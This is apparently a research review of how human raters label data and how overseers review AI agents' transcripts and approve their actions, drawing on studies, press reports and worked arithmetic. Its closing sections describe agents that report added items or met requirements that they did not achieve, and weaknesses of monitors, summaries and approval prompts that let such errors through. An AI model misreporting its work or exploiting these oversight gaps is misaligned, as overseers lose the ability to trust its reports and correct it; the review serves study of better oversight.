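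At first, the annotators wanted finer categories. By the third round, they could mark language as ableist (demeaning to disabled people) without marking it as specifically anti-autistic. Half of them did this for certain sentences when working alone, but when they relabeled those sentences in groups, they used only "explicitly anti-autistic." They also felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in a group, and chose "unrelated" instead. In the end, they asked for just two labels, anti-autistic and not anti-autistic.

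Discussion may have persuaded the raters that the finer distinction was useless. Rizvi points out that a slur aimed at people with other disabilities may also be used against autistic people. But the change could also have come from caution, because few people want to tell colleagues that a slur isn't so bad. With six raters and no comparison group, we can't tell which it was.

Agreement rose from worse than chance in the first round to moderate by the end, and it was highest with the two-way choice. The researchers converted every set of labels into ableist or not before comparing them, so the two-way choice's higher agreement wasn't simply due to having fewer options. But the sentences changed each round and the annotators were getting more practice, which may also have affected agreement. Rizvi also asked annotators which of two sentences was more ableist. This took twice as long as using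 a scale and produced the lowest agreement, which suggests that comparing isn't always easier.

Rizvi warns against oversimplifying, and the two-way choice risks doing that. A sentence that needs more context now counts as "not anti-autistic," so a moderation system trained on the labels would learn to treat unclear sentences as harmless.

Discussion also changed how annotators saw sentences they had already labeled. They had marked a clinical sentence about "atypical" responses in autistic children as implicitly ableist, but after discussing it they considered it explicitly ableist. They wanted to be able to revise earlier labels. A project that allows this should keep both versions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the discussion corrected individual mistakes or moved everyone toward one person's view.

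### Two people and 120 agent transcripts

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, kept both versions. Of these studies, this one is also the closest to an overseer's work. Im and a product manager from the same organization separately read 120 transcripts of AI agents dealing with airline and retail customers. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed company policy, and whether it had changed the customer's data only when it should. They couldn't see the verdicts of the automatic evaluators that the study was testing.

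| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Task handled correctly | 84.2% | 0.686 |
| Policy followed, before the meeting | 65.0% | not given here |
| Policy followed, after the meeting | 74.2% | 0.306 |
| Data changed only when it should be | 75.0% | 0.477 |

The policy question was the hardest, although both raters had the same policy document. They met once to discuss it and agreed that a transcript complies if its final outcome does, even if the agent made mistakes and corrected them. Each rater then answered the question again alone.

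After the meeting, the two raters agreed on 89 transcripts instead of 78, but kappa was still only 0.306. Both had started to answer "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance to about 63% on these figures. The raters left the meeting with a common rule but still often disagreed about which transcripts broke it.

The two raters disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 transcripts. They settled all 80 disputed labels in a second meeting and wrote a justification for each. Of these, 31 were policy labels, so the meeting decided about a quarter of the 120 final policy labels. This complicates the study's finding that no automatic evaluator did better on policy than a rule that always answers "compliant." The evaluators may be poor at judging policy, but the two raters also had trouble agreeing on it, even after discussing the criterion.

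The same two people who had disagreed chose the final labels, and one of them had designed the study. A third person would have been a better judge. But because Im kept the original labels, a reader can count how often the final label matched Im's first answer and how often it matched the colleague's. If it had nearly always matched Im's, the second annotator would have contributed much less than the agreement figures suggest.

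### Feeling sure together

Groups aren't always good judges of their own agreement. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 students who had worked in groups to label how much hair was visible in photographs of skin lesions. Most reported that their group had reached consensus, yet Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.62 across the groups. The researchers consider this gap notable, but 0.62 is well above chance, so students who called their group's labels consistent weren't unreasonable. Two groups scored below 0.40 and apparently didn't report much disagreement either, though this evidence is weaker because the survey was anonymous.

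The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* warns that collaboration can make people overconfident. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study by Nemeth in which jurors required to reach a unanimous verdict changed their assessments more often and ended up more confident. Requiring raters to reach consensus may likewise make them more confident in their labels, whether or not it improves the labels.

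An AI's suggestion can influence raters as the first speaker in a discussion does. If three raters all see it before they vote, their mistakes become correlated, even if they never talk to each other. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals when both had an AI's help in assessing whether defendants would reoffend. The groups' decisions were fairer as measured by accuracy equality, meaning that decisions are equally accurate for different groups of defendants. Groups were also willing to give the AI more credit for correct decisions. Neither result shows whether groups catch more of an AI's mistakes. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues note that groups don't always use AI assistance appropriately, and they explore having a language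 model argue the other side.

Early help from an AI can sometimes improve a team's decisions. In *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), teams worked on a product development problem, with the necessary information divided among the members. Teams that got critical information from a chatbot in the first half of the task made better decisions than teams that got it in the second half. But this information was more like Jain and colleagues' search results and quotations than a proposed label.

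### Error or information?

All these procedures reduce disagreement among raters, but researchers are divided on whether that is progress. Raumanns and colleagues describe an older view that every item has one correct label and disagreement is noise. On the newer view, several readings can be valid, and developers can learn something about the item from the disagreement. Raumanns and colleagues cite work by Uma and others in which keeping the disagreement led to better models.

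*AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset that also forms part of Rizvi's dissertation, gives an idea of how many judgments a majority vote can discard. Three annotators labeled each of its 2,400 sentences, and the most common label won. The final labels marked 242 sentences as ableist. But individual annotators had used that label 1,023 times, and at three per sentence, those 242 sentences can account for at most 726 of them. At least 297 other sentences, more than the dataset finally labels ableist, must therefore have had one annotator who called them ableist and was outvoted. Some of those annotators were probably careless, while others may have recognized something the majority missed, and the final labels don't distinguish between them.

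Coyne argues that how designers should treat raters' judgments depends on why the project asks for them, and distinguishes three models of what raters do. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them freely. Under *evidence*, raters help the designers learn about the world or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, raters have a say because they represent the public, and the designers should respect the result even when they think it's wrong.

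Coyne applies the models mainly to how projects select, instruct and check raters and how they combine labels, but they also imply which kinds of discussion are suitable. The questions in this table follow Coyne's own examples:

| Question for raters | Model | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | Calibrate raters against the designers' labels; let a senior adjudicator decide |
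| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | Label alone, share sources, relabel, then vote |
| Would people find these song lyrics offensive? | Evidence about a community | Ask a representative sample separately; keep the percentages |
| Should the chatbot take a side on a political controversy? | Authority | Let a representative group decide by a rule fixed in advance |

OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly fits the first row. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a rough cutoff when choosing labelers. That makes sense for labelers who stand in for the researchers, though it would be a bad way to choose people for a survey of public opinion.

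The voting arithmetic applies to a fact such as a dosage, because independent raters can converge on a correct answer. Discussion can help here, as it did in *Cicero*, because a rater with the right source can show it to the others.

The same discussion would do harm if the labels were meant to measure a community's opinion. Suppose seven raters in ten find the lyrics offensive, and after an hour of talk all ten do. Their labels now give a worse estimate of what the community thinks. Even without discussion, a majority vote would reduce the seven out of ten to a single label, "offensive." Coyne therefore recommends passing the percentage on to the reward model.

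Authority is compatible with discussion, since legislatures debate and juries deliberate, but not with coaching by the designers. Coyne calls mixing authority and extension flatly inconsistent, because a company can't claim that the public decided if it trained the raters to agree with it and removed those who didn't.

Coyne also criticizes the Slack channel that Anthropic kept open for hard cases. Anthropic had said that it mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and Coyne argues that the channel diluted the crowdworkers' judgment with the researchers' own, though perhaps out of necessity. The problem is more serious if researchers posted answers there than if they posted links to, say, medical sources and left the decision to the rater.

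Many projects don't tell raters which role they have. InstructGPT's labelers had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," and a labeler could have judged that by company policy, public opinion or their own conscience. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree. That is plausible and would be easy to test by randomly assigning raters different versions of the instructions, but Coyne offers no such experiment.

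A single answer can also raise several of these questions. In a cleaning guide, whether mixing bleach and ammonia gives off toxic gas is a question of fact, while how friendly the guide should sound is up to the company. Coyne recommends collecting a separate label for each question, with its own procedure. A project would still have to decide how to weigh a dangerous instruction against a friendly tone, and Coyne leaves open who should make that decision.

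## How instructions, managers and clients shape raters' judgements

Raters who discuss an item can only settle what their instructions leave open. Before they see it, someone else has chosen and defined the labels and decided how much time and money to spend on each judgment. Researchers have mostly studied these decisions at companies and projects that label images and video for computer vision. The workplace evidence here on rating chatbot answers comes from one study of a small university team and from press reports based on documents and workers' accounts.

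### Seven ethnicities in an email

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two annotation firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, in June and July 2019. They observed the work for several weeks, sometimes taking part, and drew on 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger firms and staff at a Berlin company that uses labeled images. The Buenos Aires firm had around 200 workers, mainly young people from very poor neighborhoods, who earned the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia firm had about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture or sometimes by the annotation.

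One of the Sofia firm's clients wanted labels for the sort of photos people keep on their phones, to train face recognition software. The client's instructions fit in a short email. Annotators had to draw a box around each face and label its sex, age and ethnicity. The seven ethnicity options were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican." None was an obvious label for someone from Nigeria, and it's unclear which one the annotators would have chosen for themselves. The age groups also overlapped, with one ending at 16 and the next starting at 16.

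Ali, an annotator who also managed the project, said nobody had asked him any questions about it. The researcher admitted they would have had trouble telling whether someone was over 65. Ali zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes and said everything was clear. He also pointed to the email, which he thought contained all the information he needed.

Eva, the firm's founder, considered this one of her most controversial projects but doubted her clients would spend time or money on such concerns. If the annotators were unsure about a label, she said, the firm would ask the client and "usually obey everything that they say."

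### Who answers a question

Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said annotators brought their questions to her. If she couldn't answer, she asked the team leader, who could ask the quality analysts, who could ask the client. On an earlier project, she had been certain of her interpretation until the client told her it was wrong, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. At both firms, people settled doubts by asking a superior more often than by discussing them with each other. When Miceli and colleagues asked what quality meant, nearly everyone said, in some form, that it meant doing what the client expects.

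One client asked several firms to count and classify the vehicles in some gas station footage so that it could hire the best firm, but it did not specify the categories. At one firm, three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst worked on an hour of video. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pickups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they went along. They also wondered whether ambulances should be a separate category. The team worried that they did not know what the client wanted, and the analyst explained that they were trying to guess what it would value most.

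To save time, each annotator counted only one kind of vehicle, so nobody would have noticed a miscount. The client wouldn't have paid for a second count.

Knowing what the labels were for would have helped here, but annotators often didn't know. For another client, the Sofia team outlined damage on photos of cars. Eva believed that the client was building an app for reporting damage to insurers or rental companies. Ali, who briefed the annotators and checked their work, had no idea what the labels were for. An annotator who knows that an insurer will use the outlines can work out that a faint scratch matters, without having to find scratches in the instructions or ask.

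### Where the bias comes from

Miceli and colleagues argue that much earlier research, which treated annotators' personal views as a major cause of biased labels, overlooks the people above the annotators. Clients choose the categories, managers explain them, and reviewers correct labels that don't fit. Annotators mostly accept the result as obvious. The researchers call this *symbolic power*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose a classification that people take for the natural order of things.

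The two explanations call for different remedies. A project team that blames annotators might train them to notice their prejudices or hire a more varied group, but neither step would have added an eighth ethnicity to the email. Miceli and colleagues want clients and annotation firms to record who chose the categories, whose product they serve, and who settled disagreements, so that anyone using the data can see whose judgment it contains.

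This is convincing for the face project. It's less clear how much of the bias in labels generally comes from managers and clients, because the researchers didn't compare any labels. Somebody else set 65 as the dividing line, but annotators still had to judge who looked 65. If two annotators had labeled the same faces, their disagreements would have shown how much the instructions left to their judgment.

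The choice of firms also favored the conclusion. The researchers picked companies with traditional management partly because they expected hierarchy to be easier to see there than on crowdworking platforms. In Sofia, Eva's firm suggested which annotators to interview, and most of them struggled to give long answers in English. Some people who called the labels self-evident may have lacked the words or the confidence to say anything more complicated.

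Annotators also had good reasons to like clear instructions. Deadlines were often tight, and people at both firms said the work was easier with clear rules and fewer labels. The gas station team had more freedom and found it stressful.

### What "slicing an apple" leaves out

Research projects standardize labels too. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) spent 14 months studying online how a large video dataset was built. Engdahl read the project's guidelines, forum and code records, watched recorded workshops, and interviewed 15 computer scientists and machine learning practitioners. Almost a thousand people had filmed their daily lives, many with head-worn cameras. Workers at two companies in the Global South then described the footage in about four million sentences.

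One guideline used slicing an apple as an example. The annotator was to mark when the person picked up the knife and apple and when they finished, and to type "#C is slicing an apple," where "#C" stands for the person wearing the camera. The labels did not cover the person's intentions or feelings, so a parent making a snack for a child and a cook making a pie would get the same sentence.

To keep the descriptions consistent, the creators had two workers annotate each five-minute piece of footage. They took the style of the labels from action recognition, a standard task in which a model names what someone is doing. The planned test thus determined much of what annotators wrote down. The creators also took the list of daily activities from an American government survey, which counts cooking breakfast as a household activity and not as childcare.

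People who filmed could negotiate. When one mentioned rock climbing, which wasn't on the list, a member of the project asked them to record it. After the dataset came out, outside scientists reported errors and the creators fixed them. Engdahl doesn't describe a similar channel for the annotators. But the interviews were with scientists and practitioners, so they are better evidence of what the creators intended than of what annotators did when an instruction made no sense.

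### Experts who edited criteria they hadn't written

*Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021) examines labeling teams that include people who know more about the subject than the developers do. "Ground truth" means the labels that developers treat as correct. The paper distinguishes principled, iterative and improvisational ways of designing labels. The gas station team, which invented categories while it counted, seems closest to improvisation.

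Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, studied a team of three developers at a private American university who were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, observed 70.8 hours of its work, and interviewed the developers and the teaching experts who helped them.

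The developers wanted a language model to score the chatbot's answers, so they wrote a first draft of the criteria from advice they found online. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, who edited the draft in a shared document and looked at chatbot answers beside the model's scores. The experts disagreed with some of the scores and tried to reword the criteria, but they made mostly small changes because they couldn't rerun the scoring to see whether the new wording helped. One expert said it took a minute to understand that the language model was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria.

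The team then asked experts to rate conversations. Each expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, rate it, and justify the rating. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over. They believed the workshops had taught them roughly how an expert would judge, but the study doesn't compare their ratings with the experts' on the same conversations. The developers also adjusted the scoring model's instructions until its rankings came closer to the ratings from experts and developers, so any misunderstanding by the developers could have carried over into the automatic scores.

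They also replaced criteria on which most answers got a perfect score. The technical lead explained that such a criterion might not be important, so the team would try another that separated the models better. This makes sense for choosing between two models, but both might pass the most important criterion every time, such as that the chatbot mustn't tell an instructor to reveal a student's medical history. If the team drops that criterion, a later version could start failing it without anyone noticing.

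Nobody ordered these experts to accept a client's view. The university paid them by the hour, they trusted the project because colleagues ran it, and one was a self-described AI skeptic. The developers still wrote the first draft and did much of the rating, largely because they had the time. This case shows that developers can end up controlling the criteria in this way, but it covers only one team at one institution, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

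### Raters who may not skip

Many of Google's Gemini raters work for an outsourcing company, GlobalLogic, or its subcontractors. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a December 2024 TechCrunch report, GlobalLogic's contractors could previously skip prompts that needed expertise they didn't have, such as coding or math. New guidance told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" instead, and to note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

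One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass a task to someone better suited to it. Google replied that raters also judge style and format. It said their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help measure how well its systems work.

Google's answer is reasonable if the form asks for each judgment separately. Suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, and the better organized one has the wrong dose. A rater with no medical knowledge can correctly say that it's better organized. If the rater must also choose the better answer overall, the note becomes essential, because without it no one can tell that the rater couldn't check the dose. The new rule may also have had a practical benefit. Raters who can skip freely may avoid long or dull prompts as well as technical ones, leaving the project with too few judgments of hard material. A project could prevent this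 by letting raters skip only the question about accuracy.

Limited time makes the problem worse. OSNews quotes a Bloomberg report on earlier Google chatbot raters, who assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. Bloomberg saw documents with convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes. Reading two 300-word answers takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, a fairly ordinary speed. That leaves 30 seconds to read the prompt, apply the instructions and check the facts. The KARYA workers took about five minutes over answers of at most 300 words. Wen and colleagues' freelancers also had three minutes per item and approved many wrong answers, but we can't infer an error rate for Google's raters from that experiment.

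*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, also lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among American data workers' problems. Its sponsors campaign on these issues, and workers who talk to campaigners or reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues. The press accounts are strongest where journalists saw the guidelines themselves, because a written rule applies to everyone on the task, whatever they think of it.

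### Objecting to a rule

A rater who thinks a rule is wrong needs someone they feel safe telling. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* relays a WIRED report on Gemini and AI Overviews contractors who lost their jobs in at least two rounds in August 2025. Many had master's degrees or doctorates. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and heard only that the project was being ramped down. The layoffs raised concerns about retaliation against attempts to unionize, though the report doesn't establish that this was the motive. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for employment and working conditions. A rater who wanted to complain to their employer about a deadline would therefore have had to go to one of those companies, not to Google, whose products the ratings serve.

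Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers aren't allowed to use AI for the work, according to internal rules that 404 Media described in September 2026 and International Business Times summarized in *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast turnaround, but must not tell the contractors they suspect which signs they noticed, because that would help cheats avoid detection. As a result, an innocent person who works fast can't easily answer the charge.

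Another contractor, who has trained models for several firms, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. We can't tell from one person's account how common this is. If 80% of careful raters prefer answer A, and one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 77%. If that one in ten instead always picks the answer most people reject, it falls to 72%. A still wins, and having enough careful raters limits the damage. It doesn't limit the damage from a bad rule, because careful raters follow the rule too.

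### What annotators say about their time, and what the software recorded

Most of this evidence comes from what people told researchers or reporters. Rechkemmer, Williams and colleagues, in *Characterizing Time Spent in Video Object Tracking Annotation Tasks* (2023), checked some of what annotators said against a record of their actions. They gave 40 full-time annotators in India one hour to draw and adjust boxes around vehicles in a 33-second video of 1,000 frames. Software logged the annotators' actions, and afterward the annotators ranked activities by how much time each had taken.

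Annotators spent an average of 727 seconds editing boxes and 197 seconds playing the video. However, they ranked editing fifth, while playing the video tied for first with zooming and panning.

The researchers conclude that annotators underestimated their editing time by a factor of three. The data can't support that figure, because participants gave ranks and levels of agreement, not minutes. Editing did take more than three times as long as playing the video, but that ratio compares two activities, not estimated time with actual time. The annotators also stepped back a frame 695 times on average. They could well have thought of this as watching the video, but the software didn't count it as playing.

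The log is also incomplete. It recorded the time annotators spent editing, playing and drawing new boxes by hand, which together took about 17 minutes of the hour. It recorded how often they zoomed but not for how long, so it can't be used to check whether they were right to rank zooming so high. It also couldn't capture them reading instructions outside the annotation window, which 26 of the 40 said they did while working.

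Interviews are therefore weak evidence for how raters divide their time, especially between activities that alternate every few seconds, but better evidence for what the rules were, whom people asked, and what happened when someone disagreed. Miceli and colleagues' main claims are of the second kind, and they watched the work as well as asking about it. Checking a complaint that instructions take longer to read than answers would require a log of the time spent reading both.

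The same experiment also tested the effect of stricter instructions. Half the annotators had to label every motor vehicle. The other half could label a vehicle only if it met several conditions, including that its brake lights came on at least once during the video, which they had to look at the whole clip to check. The group with strict rules drew far fewer boxes by hand (5 on average, against 32), presumably because fewer vehicles qualified. They also stepped back through the frames more than twice as often (961 times, against 429), though the variation between people was large.

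A rule for model outputs could work in a similar way. Raters who have to say whether an answer contains any dangerous advice should have a reason to read to the end, while those who only pick the more helpful answer may stop once they have a favorite. Such a rule could therefore reduce the skipped endings in PreferRead, but we can't tell from the vehicle study whether people reading text would respond as its annotators did.

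### Why developers want tight instructions

Developers have good reasons for specifying labels closely, the most basic being consistency. Eva told Miceli and colleagues that labeling problems come less from laziness than from people interpreting the same requirement differently, and she held alignment meetings, a form of calibration session, when annotators drew the car damage differently. Without shared rules, one rater might mark down every refusal as unhelpful while another rewards refusals as safe. The need for written rules grows with the number of raters. Google has a manual for the roughly 16,000 contractors who score its search results, as Rijo describes in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026), and that many people can't learn the standard by talking to the engineers.

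Shared rules also let developers compare results over time. If raters score one model in spring and its successor in autumn, the difference in scores means little unless the raters used the same definition of "accurate" both times. The change to the Gemini guidance could make such comparisons unreliable, because ratings of medical prompts from before and after it may come from people with different knowledge. A change in the average rating could then reflect the raters rather than the model.

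Safety is the strongest case for overruling a rater's own opinion. A developer may want every rater to reject outputs that explain how to mix bleach and ammonia, including raters who think adults should look after themselves. Under Coyne's extension model, the rater's role is to apply the developer's judgement in this way. The video project that Engdahl followed also used instructions to protect people, telling those who filmed to avoid showing identifying tattoos.

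But a mistake in a tight rule affects every label the rule governs. Suppose three raters work from a loose guideline, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is right on 89.6% of items, and the raters disagree on 48%, so an adjudicator has many items to review. Now suppose a tight rule makes all three give the same label every time, and the rule is right on 92% of items. The labels are more accurate, but the raters also agree on the 8% that are wrong, so a project that reviews only disputed items will never find those errors.

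A project can keep most of the benefit of tight rules if raters have a way to report that a rule doesn't fit. The email about faces could have included a "none of these" option. A rating form could have a box for "I followed the guideline but think the result is wrong," and someone who could change the guideline would have to read what raters wrote there. This takes time, and some raters would use the box to dispute decisions that the developers are entitled to make, but it would still be less trouble than discovering a bad guideline after training.

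### Which findings hold for model outputs

In the team that Szymanski and colleagues observed, developers wrote criteria for model outputs before experts or raters saw them. Press reports based on internal documents show that managers have changed raters' guidelines and asked raters to judge outputs on subjects they don't know.

Many image annotators came to see their categories as self-evident, but researchers haven't shown that people who rate chatbot answers do too. A Gemini contractor questioned the new rule on skipping, and the teaching experts disputed some of the automatic scores. These people had more education or standing than the annotators in Sofia, and a reporter heard the contractor's objection but wouldn't have heard any silent agreement. It's also unclear whether raters' difficult questions usually reach the client. InstructGPT's labelers could ask OpenAI's researchers in a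 chat room, a much shorter route than the one Elisabeth described.

The image findings may apply less well to comparisons of model answers, because the tasks differ. An annotator given a list of seven ethnicities has to pick one, whatever they believe, but a rater choosing the "better" answer can apply the developer's standard, their own taste or a guess about what the reviewer wants, and the label will look the same. Miceli and colleagues' case against blaming annotators is strongest for closed lists of labels. In an open preference comparison, raters' own views probably matter more, unless they have already learned what to prefer from a long guideline or a reviewer's corrections.

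## How overseers read agents' transcripts and approve their actions

A rater comparing two answers has a few hundred words to read and knows that the task ends with a choice. An overseer reading an agent's transcript may face hundreds of steps, nearly all routine, and has to decide whether anything went wrong, when often nothing did. There is usually no second transcript to compare it with, so the overseer can easily miss a step that the agent should have taken but didn't.

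Overseers do more than read finished transcripts. The 17 experienced developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set controls beforehand, planned the work with the agent and watched it run. The experiments on oversight mostly cover checking and approving. Their participants were programmers, online workers and employees of a technology company, who worked alone, without the pointing and reading aloud that help pairs at a shared screen.

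### Seven real alarms in 57

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer catches 70% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (10)** | 7 | 3 |
| **Harmless (990)** | 49.5 | 940.5 |

The reviewer raises about 57 alarms, and only seven, or one in eight, involve harmful actions. The reviewer correctly judges about 95% of harmless actions, but there are 99 harmless actions for every harmful one, so the other 5% account for most of the alarms.

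Catching all ten harmful actions would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 17%. Cutting the false flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 41%, though three harmful actions would still get through. A project could also send every flagged action to a second reviewer with the same rates. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, about seven alarms would remain and five of them would be real, but half of the harmful actions would go ahead.

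The rates are invented, and a real reviewer's rates would probably vary. Someone who has just investigated ten false alarms in a row may look less carefully at the next alarm.

### What each display leaves out

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an AI agent operates a web browser, has most of the displays an overseer is likely to see. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues used it for three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). One side of its screen lists the plan, each action and short summaries of groups of actions. The other side shows a live view of the browser and screenshots from earlier steps. The agent stops for approval before doing anything irreversible.

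| Display | What the overseer sees | What the overseer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Every recorded message, action and result | One wrong step among hundreds |
| Summary | The main steps and the outcome | A mistake within a step, or a false claim of success |
| Timeline or flowchart | The order of the steps | Whether the agent carried out each step correctly |
| Search or clustering tool | Passages that match a query, or groups of similar passages | Anything described in words nobody searched for |
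| Live view | What the agent is doing now | Whatever happened while the overseer looked away |
| Approval prompt | The next action | Earlier steps that make the action dangerous |

One participant in the first study had the agent add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The written record listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. With a live view, overseers can miss what the agent does if they look away. When the agent assumed that a family buying aquarium tickets lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, one participant noticed only because they happened to be watching at that moment.

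Approval prompts can mislead even an overseer who reads every word. A command to delete a folder called "old" looks harmless unless the overseer knows that the agent moved the only copy of a report there 20 steps earlier.

### The price of an aquarium pass

The 12 participants in that first study worked for a large technology company and ran three tasks at once. The aquarium task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes if they visited four times in a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The list of recipes was wrong in five of ten attempts, but the pizza order was wrong in only one of nine.

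Many participants looked mainly at the final result, and some checked the record only if the result seemed odd. This saves time, but a wrong price that looks plausible gives them no reason to check further. Some also settled for less than they had asked for. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that good enough, so some of the errors people let through were ones they had noticed.

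In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people finished answers and one of three handmade summaries. The summary was a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, or a "specification" that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests. When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification.

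Those percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. The researchers also used different tasks with each summary, so the errors in the tasks shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. The participants' explanations are more informative than these counts. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process look reasonable without showing how well the agent carried it out.

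The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked a specification to the full record. Twelve new participants used both, on different tasks. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that they improved only at recognizing correct answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

Participants caught errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). The green check marks may partly explain this. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a check mark beside that requirement. Raters had similar trouble when a screen showed them an AI's verdict.

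### Code that passed the checks

An agent's code is easier to test than its travel research because the overseer can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

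In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced where the other attempts went wrong:

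| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. They reran examples or asked the agent to check its own work, and a manager looking at a log of their activity might have considered them diligent. After 34 of the 43 failures, people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

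Activity was also a poor guide because participants spent more of their time without typing on tasks where they fixed the defect (62%) than on tasks where they didn't (43%). They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses. They also took nearly twice as long on the tasks they got right (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time must have gone into the repair.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After three tasks, everyone saw how their solutions had done, and the success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The feedback may have taught people what to test for, but they also had more practice by then, and there was no control group without feedback.

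Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more vigilant for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with a correct result came in between. If the extra vigilance had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate for people who met the silent defect before the visible failure. Perhaps a correct result after a failure is especially reassuring, but only six people supplied those 11 tasks, and the researchers regard the result as suggestive.

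### Following a model's reasoning

An overseer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file will naturally search the reasoning it wrote beforehand for the sentence that led to the deletion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can identify such sentences.

The researchers used reasoning that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving grade-school math problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on it. They showed 80 online workers with university degrees the later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it. The workers also saw how the later sentence would begin without the influential one.

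Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Over 50 questions, participants averaged 29%, and the best of them scored 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.)

In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model went on to something else. The more obvious choice is an earlier sentence that mentions the distance, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the problem also states the distance.

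The example also shows the limits of the test. If a fact appears twice, removing either mention may change nothing, so neither counts as an influence even though the model uses the fact. A person could also fail every question of this kind and still notice a wrong sum or a stated plan to delete files. The result most undermines overseers' attempts to explain an action by pointing to a sentence that seems to have caused it.

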